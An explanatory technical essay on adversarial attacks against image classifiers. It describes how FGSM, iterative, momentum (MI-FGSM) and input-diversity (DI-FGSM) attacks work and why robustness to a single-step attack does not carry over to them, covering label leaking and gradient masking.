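# Whether a defence against one adversarial attack works against others, tested on momentum and input-diversity attacks

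## What a claim of robustness says

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take the pixel values of a picture and return a label such as "panda" or "stop sign". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that for every deep network and every picture they tried, they found a slightly altered version of the picture, hard to tell from the original by eye, that the network mislabelled. Random noise does far less damage. Networks still correctly classified about half of a set of handwritten digits under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

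Researchers have since proposed many defences, which are changes to a classifier, its training or its input meant to prevent such errors. A paper that proposes a defence usually calls the defended model robust. This can mean that no small change to an input will fool the model, or only that one particular program for finding such changes found none, which is much easier to show.

### What the attacker may do

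A claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, the claim is often either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker free to replace the whole picture always succeeds.

For images the usual limit is the perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel. The attacker may submit any image $x'$ with

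$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon ,$$

where $x$ is the original. On the 0 to 255 scale, ε = 8 lets every colour value of every pixel go up or down by at most 8, all of them at once if the attacker likes. The budget has to stay small enough for the true label to survive. Anyone who may move each value by half the scale can turn every picture into the same plain grey, and then no classifier can do better than guess. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred attacks, keep to the customary ε = 16.

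An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the network gives a label the attacker chose beforehand. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) added a targeted version for ImageNet, a large photo dataset with many closely related classes, because untargeted attacks there can produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. The targeted version aimed for the label to which the network gave the lowest probability.

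A white-box attacker can read the attacked model's weights and compute gradients through it, and a black-box attacker cannot. Beyond that, usage varies. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define a black-box attacker as one who sees only the model's outputs. Wang and colleagues also include attackers who see nothing, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) notes that authors often use the same word for different threat models. An attacker with no access to the target can still compute an adversarial example on a surrogate, a model whose weights they have, and then give that example to the target. Robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against black-box ones, because a white-box attacker can always ignore the extra knowledge, but the converse does not hold.

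### FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD

The loss $J(\theta, x, y)$ rises as a model with weights $\theta$ gives less probability to the correct label $y$ for the image $x$. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction to change each colour value to increase the loss.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

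$$x^{*} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so it moves every value with a non-zero gradient by the full ε. The reasoning comes from linear models, for which FGSM is exact. If the model's output were a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of $n$ inputs with average absolute weight $m$, the change $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ would shift it by $\varepsilon m n$, and no other change within the budget could shift it further. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so changes too small to notice can add up to a different label. For a deep network, FGSM is a good approximation as long as the loss keeps roughly the same slope across the whole budget. Where the loss curves, the slope at $x$ may give a useless direction.

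Kurakin and colleagues therefore cut the step into small pieces and recomputed the gradient after each. Their basic iterative method (BIM, or I-FGSM) is

$$x^{*}_0 = x, \qquad x^{*}_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{ x^{*}_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{*}_t, y)\big)\Big\}.$$

Clipping resets any value more than ε from the original, or outside the 0 to 255 scale, to the nearest limit. They used ten steps of size α = 1 for ε = 8. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) instead sets α = ε/T for T steps, so no value can move more than ε from the original.

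Projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it, differs mainly in where it starts:

$$x^{*}_0 = x + u, \qquad x^{*}_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big( x^{*}_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{*}_t, y)\big)\Big),$$

with $u$ a random change within the budget and $\Pi$ the projection onto the nearest allowed image. (The "descent" is on the negative of the loss.) An attacker can restart it from many random points and keep the best result. The targeted version of each attack puts the desired label in place of $y$ and subtracts the step.

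None of these procedures guarantees an error. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the target misclassifies. Some papers attack only images that the target already classifies correctly, while others attack all images and so count the target's ordinary mistakes as successes, which raises the rate.

### Adversarial training and the worst case

Goodfellow and colleagues also used their attack as a defence. While training a network on handwritten digits, they weighted clean images and FGSM versions of them equally in the loss, and recomputed the FGSM versions as the network changed. When the attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the pixel range, the network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

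Mądry and colleagues gave adversarial training its general form, a minimisation over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of images with their labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. In practice, for each batch of images, the training program runs an attack to approximate the maximum, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the images the attack returned. Training on FGSM examples solves the inner problem as if the loss were linear. PGD approximates the maximum more closely but needs more gradient computations. If the true maximum is small enough for some image, no attack can fool the model on it with an allowed change, but training lowers the loss only at the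 points its own attack reaches.

Robust accuracy expresses the same worst case as a share of images. For a classifier $f$ and $N$ test images,

$$A(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \min_{\|x'-x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x') = y_i\big].$$

An image counts as correct only if the classifier labels every allowed version of it correctly. There are too many versions to check one by one. At ε = 16, each of the 268,203 values in that photograph can take up to 33 levels, so the number of allowed versions has about 400,000 digits. Evaluators instead run an attack, which picks one version of each image, and count how many the classifier still gets right. Because the classifier may mislabel an allowed version that the attack didn't pick, the measured accuracy can be too high for the images tested but never too low.

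This makes the evidence lopsided. One success within the budget shows that the network is not robust on that image, however many other attacks fail. (Carlini and colleagues insist that a success outside the stated budget does not break the defence, because robustness was claimed only within that budget.) A failure may mean either that no adversarial example exists within the budget or that the search was poor. When Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an ordinary network with no defence, FGSM failed on 27.7% of the images, but I-FGSM fooled the network on every image.

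The same thing happens, less dramatically, with a defence that works. Mądry and colleagues trained a network with PGD on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At ε = 8 it classified 56.1% of the test images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. All three figures are upper bounds on the network's robust accuracy at that ε, so the lowest is the most informative. Running several attacks can lower the bound further if an image counts as correct only when every attack fails on it. Two attacks that each fool 40 images out of 100, with 10 images in common, leave 30 correct, although either attack alone would leave 60. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of defended models, therefore uses AutoAttack, a fixed collection of white-box and black-box attacks, and still invites outsiders to try attacks built for a particular defence. A mathematical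 proof can instead give a lower bound on robust accuracy, but Carlini and colleagues caution that current methods often work only for networks designed with the proof in mind, and cover only the specific images examined.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) shows how large the error can be. It defines a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the true worst-case loss minus the loss under that attack. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, PixelDefend, which cleans each image before classifying it, had an accuracy of 75% under the kind of attack its inventors had used, compared with 47% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Under stronger attacks, PixelDefend dropped below 10% while the adversarially trained network stayed just under 47%, so the original tests had ranked the two defences in the wrong order.

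### Two meanings of "transfer"

The literature uses "transfer" for two unrelated things. Usually it means that an adversarial example made on one model, the surrogate, also fools another, the target. Szegedy and colleagues observed this even between networks trained on separate halves of the data. Transfer varies in degree and can be much stronger in one direction than the other. Two of their linear digit classifiers differed only in how strongly training had penalised large weights. Examples made on the more heavily penalised classifier fooled the other 87.1% of the time. In the opposite direction the error was 11.7%, barely above the ordinary 10%, though the changes to the images were also smaller.

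Other authors apply the word "transfer" to defences. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) examines whether robustness gained against one type of change holds against another. Using "transfer" for examples and "carry over" for robustness avoids confusion.

Robustness carrying over from one attack to another is different from adversarial examples transferring from one model to another. Suppose a laboratory defends two classifiers, K and L, and tests both on the same 100 images with the same budget. White-box FGSM fools each of them on 5 images, while white-box I-FGSM fools K on 90 and L on 7. The laboratory then computes I-FGSM examples on an undefended surrogate, and these fool K on 60 images and L on 4. The surrogate's examples therefore transfer to K, whose robustness to FGSM does not carry over to I-FGSM, but hardly transfer to L, whose robustness does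 carry over.

Suppose the surrogate's examples had fooled K on only 4 images as well. K would have looked as safe as L in tests with FGSM and the surrogate, but a direct attack would still have fooled it on 90 images. Uesato and colleagues describe a model like this, which lost almost no accuracy to examples from another model although its true accuracy under attack was 0%.

### How far a result reaches

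A good result against one attack invites generalisation in three directions, and each needs its own support.

The smallest extension of a robustness claim is to another algorithm with the same budget and access, such as from FGSM to PGD. True robust accuracy justifies this extension by definition, because the minimum already covers every image that any such algorithm could return. If accuracy falls when the algorithm changes, the earlier figure overestimated robust accuracy.

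A claim of robustness is harder to extend to a different surrogate or a different level of attacker access. White-box robustness covers both changes, but few evaluations establish it, and a test with examples from one surrogate provides little evidence about examples from another. Even the ranking of attacks can change. Dong and colleagues measured success rates of 72.3% for FGSM and 100.0% for I-FGSM on Inception v3. When they tested the same adversarial images on Inception v4, FGSM had the higher rate, 28.2% compared with 22.8%.

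The longest step is from robustness within ε to robustness against another kind of change, such as rotating or warping the picture. Even perfect robust accuracy within ε doesn't prove robustness to these changes, because they allow a different set of images. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* found that adversarial training against elastic deformation, a smooth warping, sometimes made models less robust to other changes. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that robustness to small pixel changes unavoidably conflicts with robustness to shifting the picture in a simple two-class problem, where one input feature is highly informative and the rest are weak. A classifier that relies on the strong feature withstands small pixel changes, but shifting the picture by up to three pixels in each direction can put that feature in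 any of 49 positions and hide it among the others. A classifier that ignores those positions withstands the shift but has only weak features left, and small pixel changes can overturn those.

MI-FGSM steps along an accumulated sum of past gradients, and DI-FGSM takes each gradient on a randomly resized and padded copy of the image. Both are still limited to small pixel changes, since DI-FGSM uses the resized copy only to compute the gradient, and the image that reaches the target lies within ε of the original. So the inference "the model resists FGSM, therefore it resists MI-FGSM and DI-FGSM" involves a change of algorithm and, when the attacker works from a surrogate, often a change of access too. If "resists FGSM" meant high robust accuracy at that budget, the conclusion would follow without any experiment. But a test with FGSM only counts failed attacks, so the inference also needs the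 premise that FGSM would have found adversarial examples for this model if there were any.

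## How momentum and input-diversity attacks work

MI-FGSM and DI-FGSM each change one thing in I-FGSM to make its adversarial examples transfer better to other models. I-FGSM's examples usually transfer worse than those from a single FGSM step, so an attacker without access to the target model gains little from the extra computation.

### MI-FGSM step by step

Momentum is an old technique from numerical optimisation. A program that searches for the highest point of a function adds part of its earlier movement to each new step, which carries it past small bumps and poor local peaks. Dong and colleagues built this into I-FGSM. The attacker chooses a budget ε, a number of steps T and a decay factor μ, sets the step size to α = ε/T, and starts from the original image with an empty total, $g_0 = 0$. Each step then consists of two operations:

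$$g_{t+1} = \mu \, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{*}_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{*}_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{*}_{t+1} = x^{*}_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

The momentum attack divides each gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its components. Dong and colleagues added this step because the gradient's scale varied from one iteration to the next. Without it, a single iteration where the loss was steep could outweigh all the others in the total. I-FGSM doesn't need this correction because it uses only the signs of each gradient, and dividing by a positive number doesn't change them.

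Each step multiplies the old total by the decay factor μ, so a gradient from $k$ steps ago has weight $\mu^k$. With μ = 0, only the current gradient counts, and with μ = 1, all gradients count equally. The sign step is the same as in I-FGSM, except that it uses the total instead of the current gradient.

Take one colour value of one pixel, with ε = 16 and ten steps, so that each step is 1.6. Suppose the first four normalised gradients for this value are +0.6, −0.2, +0.5 and −0.1. (Real ones are far smaller, since their absolute values over the whole photograph add up to 1, but only their relative sizes matter here.)

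| Step | Gradient | I-FGSM: total change so far | MI-FGSM: accumulated gradient, μ = 1 | MI-FGSM: total change so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | +1.6 | 0.6 | +1.6 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | +3.2 |
| 3 | +0.5 | +1.6 | 0.9 | +4.8 |
| 4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | +6.4 |

I-FGSM ends where it started because it uses only the sign of each gradient, so the weak −0.1 cancels the strong +0.5. MI-FGSM's accumulated gradient retains the sizes and stays positive throughout, so the attack moves the value by 6.4. With a smaller decay factor of μ = 0.3, the accumulated gradient dips to −0.02 at the second step, and the value ends at +3.2. The example assumes the same gradients for both attacks. In a real run, they would differ from the third step on because the two attacks would by then be working on different images.

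### DI-FGSM and the combined attack

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, left the accumulation out and changed the image on which the surrogate computes the gradient. They borrowed the idea from data augmentation, the practice of training a network on cropped, resized or rotated versions of its images so that it doesn't overfit the originals. Their attack, which they call DI²-FGSM, is

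$$x^{*}_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{ x^{*}_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, D(x^{*}_t; p), y)\big)\Big\},$$

where $D(x^{*}_t; p)$ is a random copy of the image with probability p and the image itself otherwise. To make a copy of a 299 by 299 photograph, the attack picks a side length between 299 and 329 at random, resizes the photograph to it, and places the result at a random position in a 330 by 330 frame of zeros. With whole-pixel positions, that allows 11,439 different copies. Resizing and padding are differentiable, so the chain rule carries the gradient back from the copy to the pixels of the original. Xie and colleagues also tried rotating and flipping the image, but resizing and padding gave the best transfer.

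The combined attack, M-DI²-FGSM, uses the MI-FGSM update but takes each gradient on $D(x^{*}_t; p)$. Setting μ = 0 in the combined attack gives DI-FGSM, and setting p = 0 gives MI-FGSM. With both at zero, what remains is I-FGSM, and a single step of I-FGSM with α = ε is FGSM. MI-FGSM with one step is also FGSM whatever the value of μ, because the total then holds only one gradient. (A single step of DI-FGSM is not quite FGSM unless p = 0, since the gradient may come from a copy.)

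DI-FGSM uses one random copy of the image per step. If a gradient component depends on exactly where the image sits in the frame, its sign will tend to flip from copy to copy, and the steps will partly cancel. In the combined attack, this cancelling happens earlier, because the attack adds up the gradients from different copies before taking the sign.

### Success on undefended networks

Dong and colleagues tested MI-FGSM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and Xie and colleagues tested DI-FGSM on 5,000. Both teams used only photographs that every network in the test classified correctly without an attack. Two later studies repeated the comparison with other surrogates. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, used half the usual budget, and the 2026 review by Wang and colleagues reran many attacks under identical settings.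 The table gives the percentage of images that the target, an undefended network, misclassified.

| Study | Surrogate → target | ε | Steps | FGSM | I-FGSM | DI-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Inception v3 → Inception v4 | 16 | 10 | 28.2 | 22.8 | – | 48.8 | – |
| Xie and colleagues | Inception v3 → Inception v4 | 15 | 18 or 19 | 23.5 | 14.8 | 35.5 | 36.6 | 63.9 |
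| Tao and colleagues | ResNet-34 → Inception v3 | 8 | 10 | – | 20.6 | 35.6 | 36.8 | 54.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 → Inception v3 | 16 | 10 | 32.8 | 17.7 | – | 37.4 | 57.1 |

Results can be compared safely only within a row. MI-FGSM's 48.8% in one study and DI-FGSM's 35.5% in another, by Xie and colleagues, don't show that momentum is better than input diversity, because MI-FGSM reached only 36.6% in the second study, about the same as DI-FGSM. Xie and colleagues used a slightly smaller budget, different photographs, and nearly twice as many steps, each of size 1. When they computed the examples on a residual network, ResNet-152, instead, DI-FGSM did better than MI-FGSM on Inception v4, with 49.0% against 44.1%.

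The two techniques can be combined effectively. For examples made on Inception v4 and tested on Inception v3, input diversity raised I-FGSM's success rate by 21.3 percentage points, momentum raised it by 29.1, and the two together raised it by 50.4, exactly the sum. The gains may not add up exactly for the other pairs of undefended networks on which I-FGSM was tested, but from Inception v3 to Inception v4 the combined gain was larger than the sum. This suggests that momentum and input diversity don't correct the same fault in the same way, because using both should then have added little to using one.

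Momentum and input diversity improve little on I-FGSM when the attacker can see the target's weights, because I-FGSM's success rate is already close to 100%. Input diversity can even lower it slightly. In Xie and colleagues' white-box test on Inception-ResNet v2, the rate was 97.9% for I-FGSM and 95.8% for DI-FGSM. The gain is therefore mainly in transfer, so a model tested only on transferred I-FGSM examples can seem more robust than it is. Xie and colleagues' I-FGSM examples left an undefended Inception v4 correct on 85.2% of the photographs, a figure that would make a new defence seem fairly robust. The combined attack, from the same surrogate and within the same budget, left the network correct on only 36.1%.

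How much an attacker gains depends on the target and the task. In the review's tests, momentum raised the success rate on ViT, a transformer-based image classifier, only from 7.5% to 14.5%, and adding input diversity raised it to 27.5%. In the same tests, MI-FGSM beat plain FGSM by 4.6 points on Inception v3, a much smaller lead than in the original paper.

Targeted examples transfer far less well. Dong and colleagues computed them on six networks at once, with a budget of 48, three times the usual. On undefended networks not among the six, MI-FGSM produced the chosen label for 11.4% to 17.6% of the images and I-FGSM for 3.3% to 9.0%. *Evaluation of Momentum Diverse Input Iterative Fast Gradient Sign Method* (Milton, 2018) tested a version of the combined attack outside ImageNet, in a contest to make a hidden face-recognition system mistake one person for another. The entry finished 14th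 of 132 teams, but its score of 1.404 was barely better than the organisers' baseline of 1.407. Milton used other image transformations, such as blurring and shearing, and had to train the surrogate himself, so the result is weak evidence about resizing and padding.

### Underfitting and overfitting the surrogate

Dong and colleagues explain these results by analogy with training a model. A model underfits if it is too simple to match its training data, and overfits if it matches the quirks of that data and then does badly on new data. In the analogy, the adversarial example corresponds to the model, the surrogate to the training data, and transfer to performance on new data.

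On this account, FGSM underfits because it treats the loss as linear across the whole budget. One sign of this is that its white-box success rate on Inception v3 fell when Dong and colleagues made the budget large, even though a larger budget can only give an attacker more options. I-FGSM follows the surrogate's loss closely but greedily. Different networks have similar decision boundaries (the surfaces in image space where the predicted label changes), but each also has small, irregular pockets of its own, and I-FGSM can end in one of the surrogate's, where the example probably fools no other network. Momentum is supposed to carry the attack past these pockets, and random copies are supposed to make them harder to exploit, since a change that works only at one exact size and position will fail on most copies.

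Varying the number of steps provides some direct evidence for the analogy. With one step, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM are identical. As Dong and colleagues increased the number from one to ten, I-FGSM's success on networks other than the surrogate gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. Using more surrogates also has the effect the analogy predicts. With any one of three surrogates, I-FGSM fooled Inception v4 on 20.8% to 22.8% of the images, compared with about 28% for FGSM. When the attack averaged the outputs of all three surrogates, I-FGSM's success rate rose to 61.0%, compared with 39.9% for FGSM and 81.2% for MI-FGSM. With more surrogates, which correspond to training data in the analogy, I-FGSM's closer fit became an advantage over FGSM.

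The effect of the decay factor μ also fits this account. Dong and colleagues varied μ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and found that success on other networks rose to a single peak near μ = 1 and then declined. At μ = 0 the attack is I-FGSM. At μ = 2 the first gradient outweighs all later ones together, so if a pixel's gradients are of similar size, every step has the same sign as the first and the result is FGSM. Transfer is therefore best between I-FGSM, which overfits, and an attack close to FGSM, which underfits.

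Their measurement of update directions is weaker evidence. They computed the cosine similarity between successive updates, which is 1 if two updates point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, and found higher values for MI-FGSM. But the running total nearly guarantees this. With μ = 1, the ninth and tenth totals share nine gradients. Even if all ten gradients were equally long and at right angles to one another, those two totals would have a cosine similarity of about 0.95. The measurement confirms that momentum steadies the attack, but not that this steadiness makes the examples transfer.

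For input diversity, Xie and colleagues varied p from 0 to 1 while attacking six networks together and testing on a seventh. As p rose, the attack succeeded more often on the seventh network and less often on the six. A small p gave much of the gain on the seventh with only a slight loss on the six. One would expect this trade-off if random copies reduce overfitting, because at p = 1 the attack never uses the unaltered image. DI-FGSM's success also kept rising between 15 and 31 steps, on both the networks it was attacking and the one left out, whereas extra steps had reduced I-FGSM's transfer in Dong and colleagues' experiment.

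Random copies can also help attacks that don't use sign steps. Xie and colleagues added them to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that causes an error instead of keeping the change within a fixed limit on its size. The success rate of examples made on Inception v3 and tested on Inception v4 rose from 5.7% to 16.8%. They hypothesise that networks trained on the same photographs have broadly similar decision boundaries, and that an example that survives resizing probably lies in a wider region of error that other networks share, but they left testing this for later. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that resizing improves transfer from ordinary surrogates but worsens it from adversarially trained ones.

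Momentum reduces overfitting but does not eliminate it. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) ran MI-FGSM on a ResNet-50 surrogate for 300 steps instead of 10 to test whether extra computation alone would improve transfer. Success fell from 34.5% to 30.4% on Inception v3, and improved little or fell slightly on the other targets. Tao and colleagues note that transfer attacks perform about equally well on CIFAR-10's small images, and suggest that ImageNet's much larger images make it easier for some attacks to overfit.

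### Whether larger perturbations explain the gain

Dong and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that steady updates may produce a larger overall change to the image. The budget ε limits only the largest change to any one value, so two examples with the same ε can differ greatly in their overall change. This is measured by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the worked example above, I-FGSM left the value unchanged after four steps, while MI-FGSM moved it by 6.4, both within the budget of 16. If the same thing happens across the image, MI-FGSM's examples have a much larger L2 norm and may transfer better for that reason alone.

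Tao and colleagues compared attacked images with the originals using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which rises as two sets of images become less alike. At ε = 8, the distance was 11.7 for I-FGSM and 30.3 for MI-FGSM, so momentum made the changes considerably more noticeable within the same budget.

Perturbation size can't fully explain why MI-FGSM's examples transfer better. FGSM uses the full ε wherever the gradient is non-zero, so MI-FGSM's perturbations can hardly have a larger L2 norm. Yet MI-FGSM's examples transferred better than FGSM's in all three studies in the table that tested both attacks. Size may still account for part of the gap between MI-FGSM and I-FGSM.

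The appendix to Dong and colleagues' paper reports an experiment that limits the L2 norm directly. In place of the sign step, each attack moved a fixed L2 distance along the gradient or the accumulated gradient. From Inception v3 to Inception v4, the single-step version succeeded on 41.0% of the images, the plain iterative version on 39.9% and the momentum version on 67.6%. The limit doesn't equalise the sizes of the changes, because ten steps of ε/10 cover the full distance ε only if they all point the same way. Ten steps at right angles to one another end at about 32% of that distance, so the steadier attack still moves further. The experiment does confirm the point about FGSM, since the single-step version always uses the whole distance and did much worse than the momentum version.

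Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, also objected that one can't fairly compare the original MI-FGSM with a plain iterative attack, because their perturbations differ in size. They studied "interactions" between pixel changes, which are positive when the changes together do more to fool the network than the sum of what each does alone, as when several pixels form a false edge that disappears if one of them is missing. Using two ResNets and two DenseNets, they generated perturbations under many different settings and stopped each one at the same L2 norm. Perturbations with larger average interactions transferred less well, so something other than size affects transfer.

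They also proved that iterative attacks tend to create larger interactions between pixels than single-step attacks, and that momentum reduces these interactions in most cases. The proof covers a close variant of MI-FGSM that uses a running average instead of a running total, to keep the sizes comparable, and takes gradient steps without the sign function. The result supports the overfitting account by defining "overfitting" more precisely. A perturbation overfits if its effect depends on many pixels working together in a way specific to the surrogate.

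### Recent work on why momentum helps

In their 2026 review, Wang and colleagues keep the original explanation that momentum steadies the updates and reduces overfitting to the surrogate. They describe momentum as a widely adopted part of transfer attacks. Other researchers have recently asked whether MI-FGSM is a good optimiser and what kind of maximum a transferable example should reach.

Tao and colleagues analyse MI-FGSM using optimisation theory. Momentum steadies the direction given by the sign function, but the sign function gives a value with a tiny accumulated gradient the same size step as one with a huge accumulated gradient. MI-FGSM is therefore not guaranteed to reach the maximum, even when the loss has a simple shape with a single peak. Their replacement, AdaMI, divides each value's accumulated gradient by a running measure of its past size and shrinks the steps over time. They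 prove that AdaMI converges when the loss is concave, meaning that it curves downward everywhere. They argue that this assumption is reasonable within a small perturbation budget, though the loss of a deep network may not satisfy it.

In experiments, AdaMI raised the loss faster than MI-FGSM, but transfer success from ResNet-34 to Inception v3 rose only from 36.8% to 38.4% when AdaMI replaced MI-FGSM. Adding momentum to I-FGSM had raised it by 16.2 points in the same test. Better convergence on the surrogate therefore seems to contribute little to transfer by itself, as one would expect from the overfitting account.

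A newer version of that account concerns the shape of the loss around the finished example. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) distinguishes sharp maxima, where the loss drops quickly under small changes, from flat maxima, where small changes to the model's weights hardly affect it. Another network is in effect the surrogate with different weights, so an example at a flat maximum has a better chance of fooling it. The loss at that maximum must also be high, or the example would not fool any network.

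Attacks that search for flat maxima transfer much better. In the review's tests with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the most successful of them, MEF, fooled Inception v3 on 91.4% of the images, compared with 37.4% for MI-FGSM. At each step, MEF samples points around the current image to find where the loss is lowest, then raises the loss there. The pockets that Dong and colleagues described would be sharp maxima, and momentum may help by carrying the attack past some of them. But MI-FGSM doesn't sample the loss around its current image, so its update rule doesn't prevent it from stopping at a sharp maximum.

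## Defences trained on the single-step attack

Adversarial training with FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues tried on handwritten digits, can make a network almost immune to FGSM, but many networks trained this way fail on almost every image when an attack takes several steps. Vivek and Babu trained one on CIFAR-10 in *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*. Its accuracy was 94.0% on unaltered test images and 98.5% on FGSM images at ε = 8, but fell to 0.3% under seven-step I-FGSM and 0.1% under seven-step PGD at the same ε. An undefended network of the same design scored less than 0.1% under either multi-step attack, so the training gave almost no protection against them.

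This is an extreme case of attack-specific robustness. Nearly every test image had an adversarial example within the budget, but FGSM found almost none of them. The network was also more accurate on the attacked images than on the originals, which should not happen if the attack works at all.

### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found the same oddity when they trained Inception v3 on ImageNet. In each batch of 32 photographs, they replaced 16 with attacked versions computed on the current network. They drew a new ε between 0 and 16 for each photograph, because networks trained at a single ε became robust only at that ε. They trained one network on FGSM examples and another on examples from a single step towards the label to which the network gave the lowest probability. They tested each network on 50,000 photographs, using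 the attack from its training. The table gives the percentage classified correctly.

| Attack used for training and testing | No attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 88.7 | 87.0 |
| Single step towards the least likely label | 77.3 | 72.8 | 73.1 | 73.4 | 72.0 |

Kurakin and colleagues base their explanation on the FGSM formula, which contains the correct label $y$. The pattern of increases and decreases that FGSM adds to a photograph therefore depends on $y$, and because the attack takes only one step, the pattern is simple and predictable. A network that sees many such patterns in training can learn to recognise them and infer the label from the perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. They count an image's label as leaked if the network correctly classifies the adversarial example made with the true label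 but misclassifies the one made without it.

The effect disappeared when they used an attack that doesn't need the true label, or one that takes several steps and so produces less predictable patterns. They advise against measuring robustness with standard FGSM and suggest replacing $y$ with the network's predicted label. They also re-examined the digit classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues and found that it had leaked 79 labels out of 10,000 when each pixel could change by 0.3 of the pixel range. That was too few to lift its accuracy on adversarial digits above its accuracy on clean ones, which is why nobody had noticed the leak.

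The choice of label made a large difference in a shorter training run. After 90,000 batches, a network trained on ordinary FGSM examples classified 85.3% of FGSM images correctly at ε = 8, ten points more than on clean photographs. A network trained on FGSM examples made with predicted labels reached only 40.9%, slightly better than the 37.9% of a network with no adversarial training. However, training on examples made towards the least likely label gave 76.2% on the same test without using the true label, so one can't conclude that all resistance to FGSM comes from leaked labels.

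*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes the explanation. It reports higher accuracy on adversarial examples than on clean images even when the attack did not use the true labels, and treats this as a natural result of training on single-step examples. On this view, the network need not extract information from the perturbation. Training may have changed the loss function so that a step along the gradient at the clean image lowers the loss.

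Preventing label leaking doesn't make the robustness carry over to I-FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on a single-step attack that targets the least likely label, and it showed no leaking when tested with that attack. At ε = 16, its accuracy under the attack was 73.9%, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary network. Under I-FGSM, its accuracy was 23.2%, compared with 25.9% for the ordinary network. Under the iterated version of the least-likely-label attack, both were below 2%.

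### Gradient masking

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, trace the failure to the training objective itself. Training on FGSM examples replaces the inner maximum of adversarial training with the loss at one point, the FGSM example $x^{*}_{\mathrm{FGSM}}(\theta)$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ J\big(\theta, x^{*}_{\mathrm{FGSM}}(\theta), y\big) \Big].$$

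The weights $\theta$ appear twice here. They determine how high the loss is at the FGSM example, and also where the FGSM example lies. A flexible network can therefore reach a low value in two very different ways. It can have a low loss everywhere within the budget, which is real robustness, or it can have a loss so curved around $x$ that the gradient leads FGSM to a harmless point:

$$J\big(\theta, x^{*}_{\mathrm{FGSM}}(\theta), y\big) \;\ll\; \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} J(\theta, x', y).$$

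The training objective gives the same score to a robust model and to one whose loss surface is curved in a way that makes the single-step attack fail. Tramèr and colleagues call the curved solution a degenerate minimum. It is a case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the gradient no longer points towards them.

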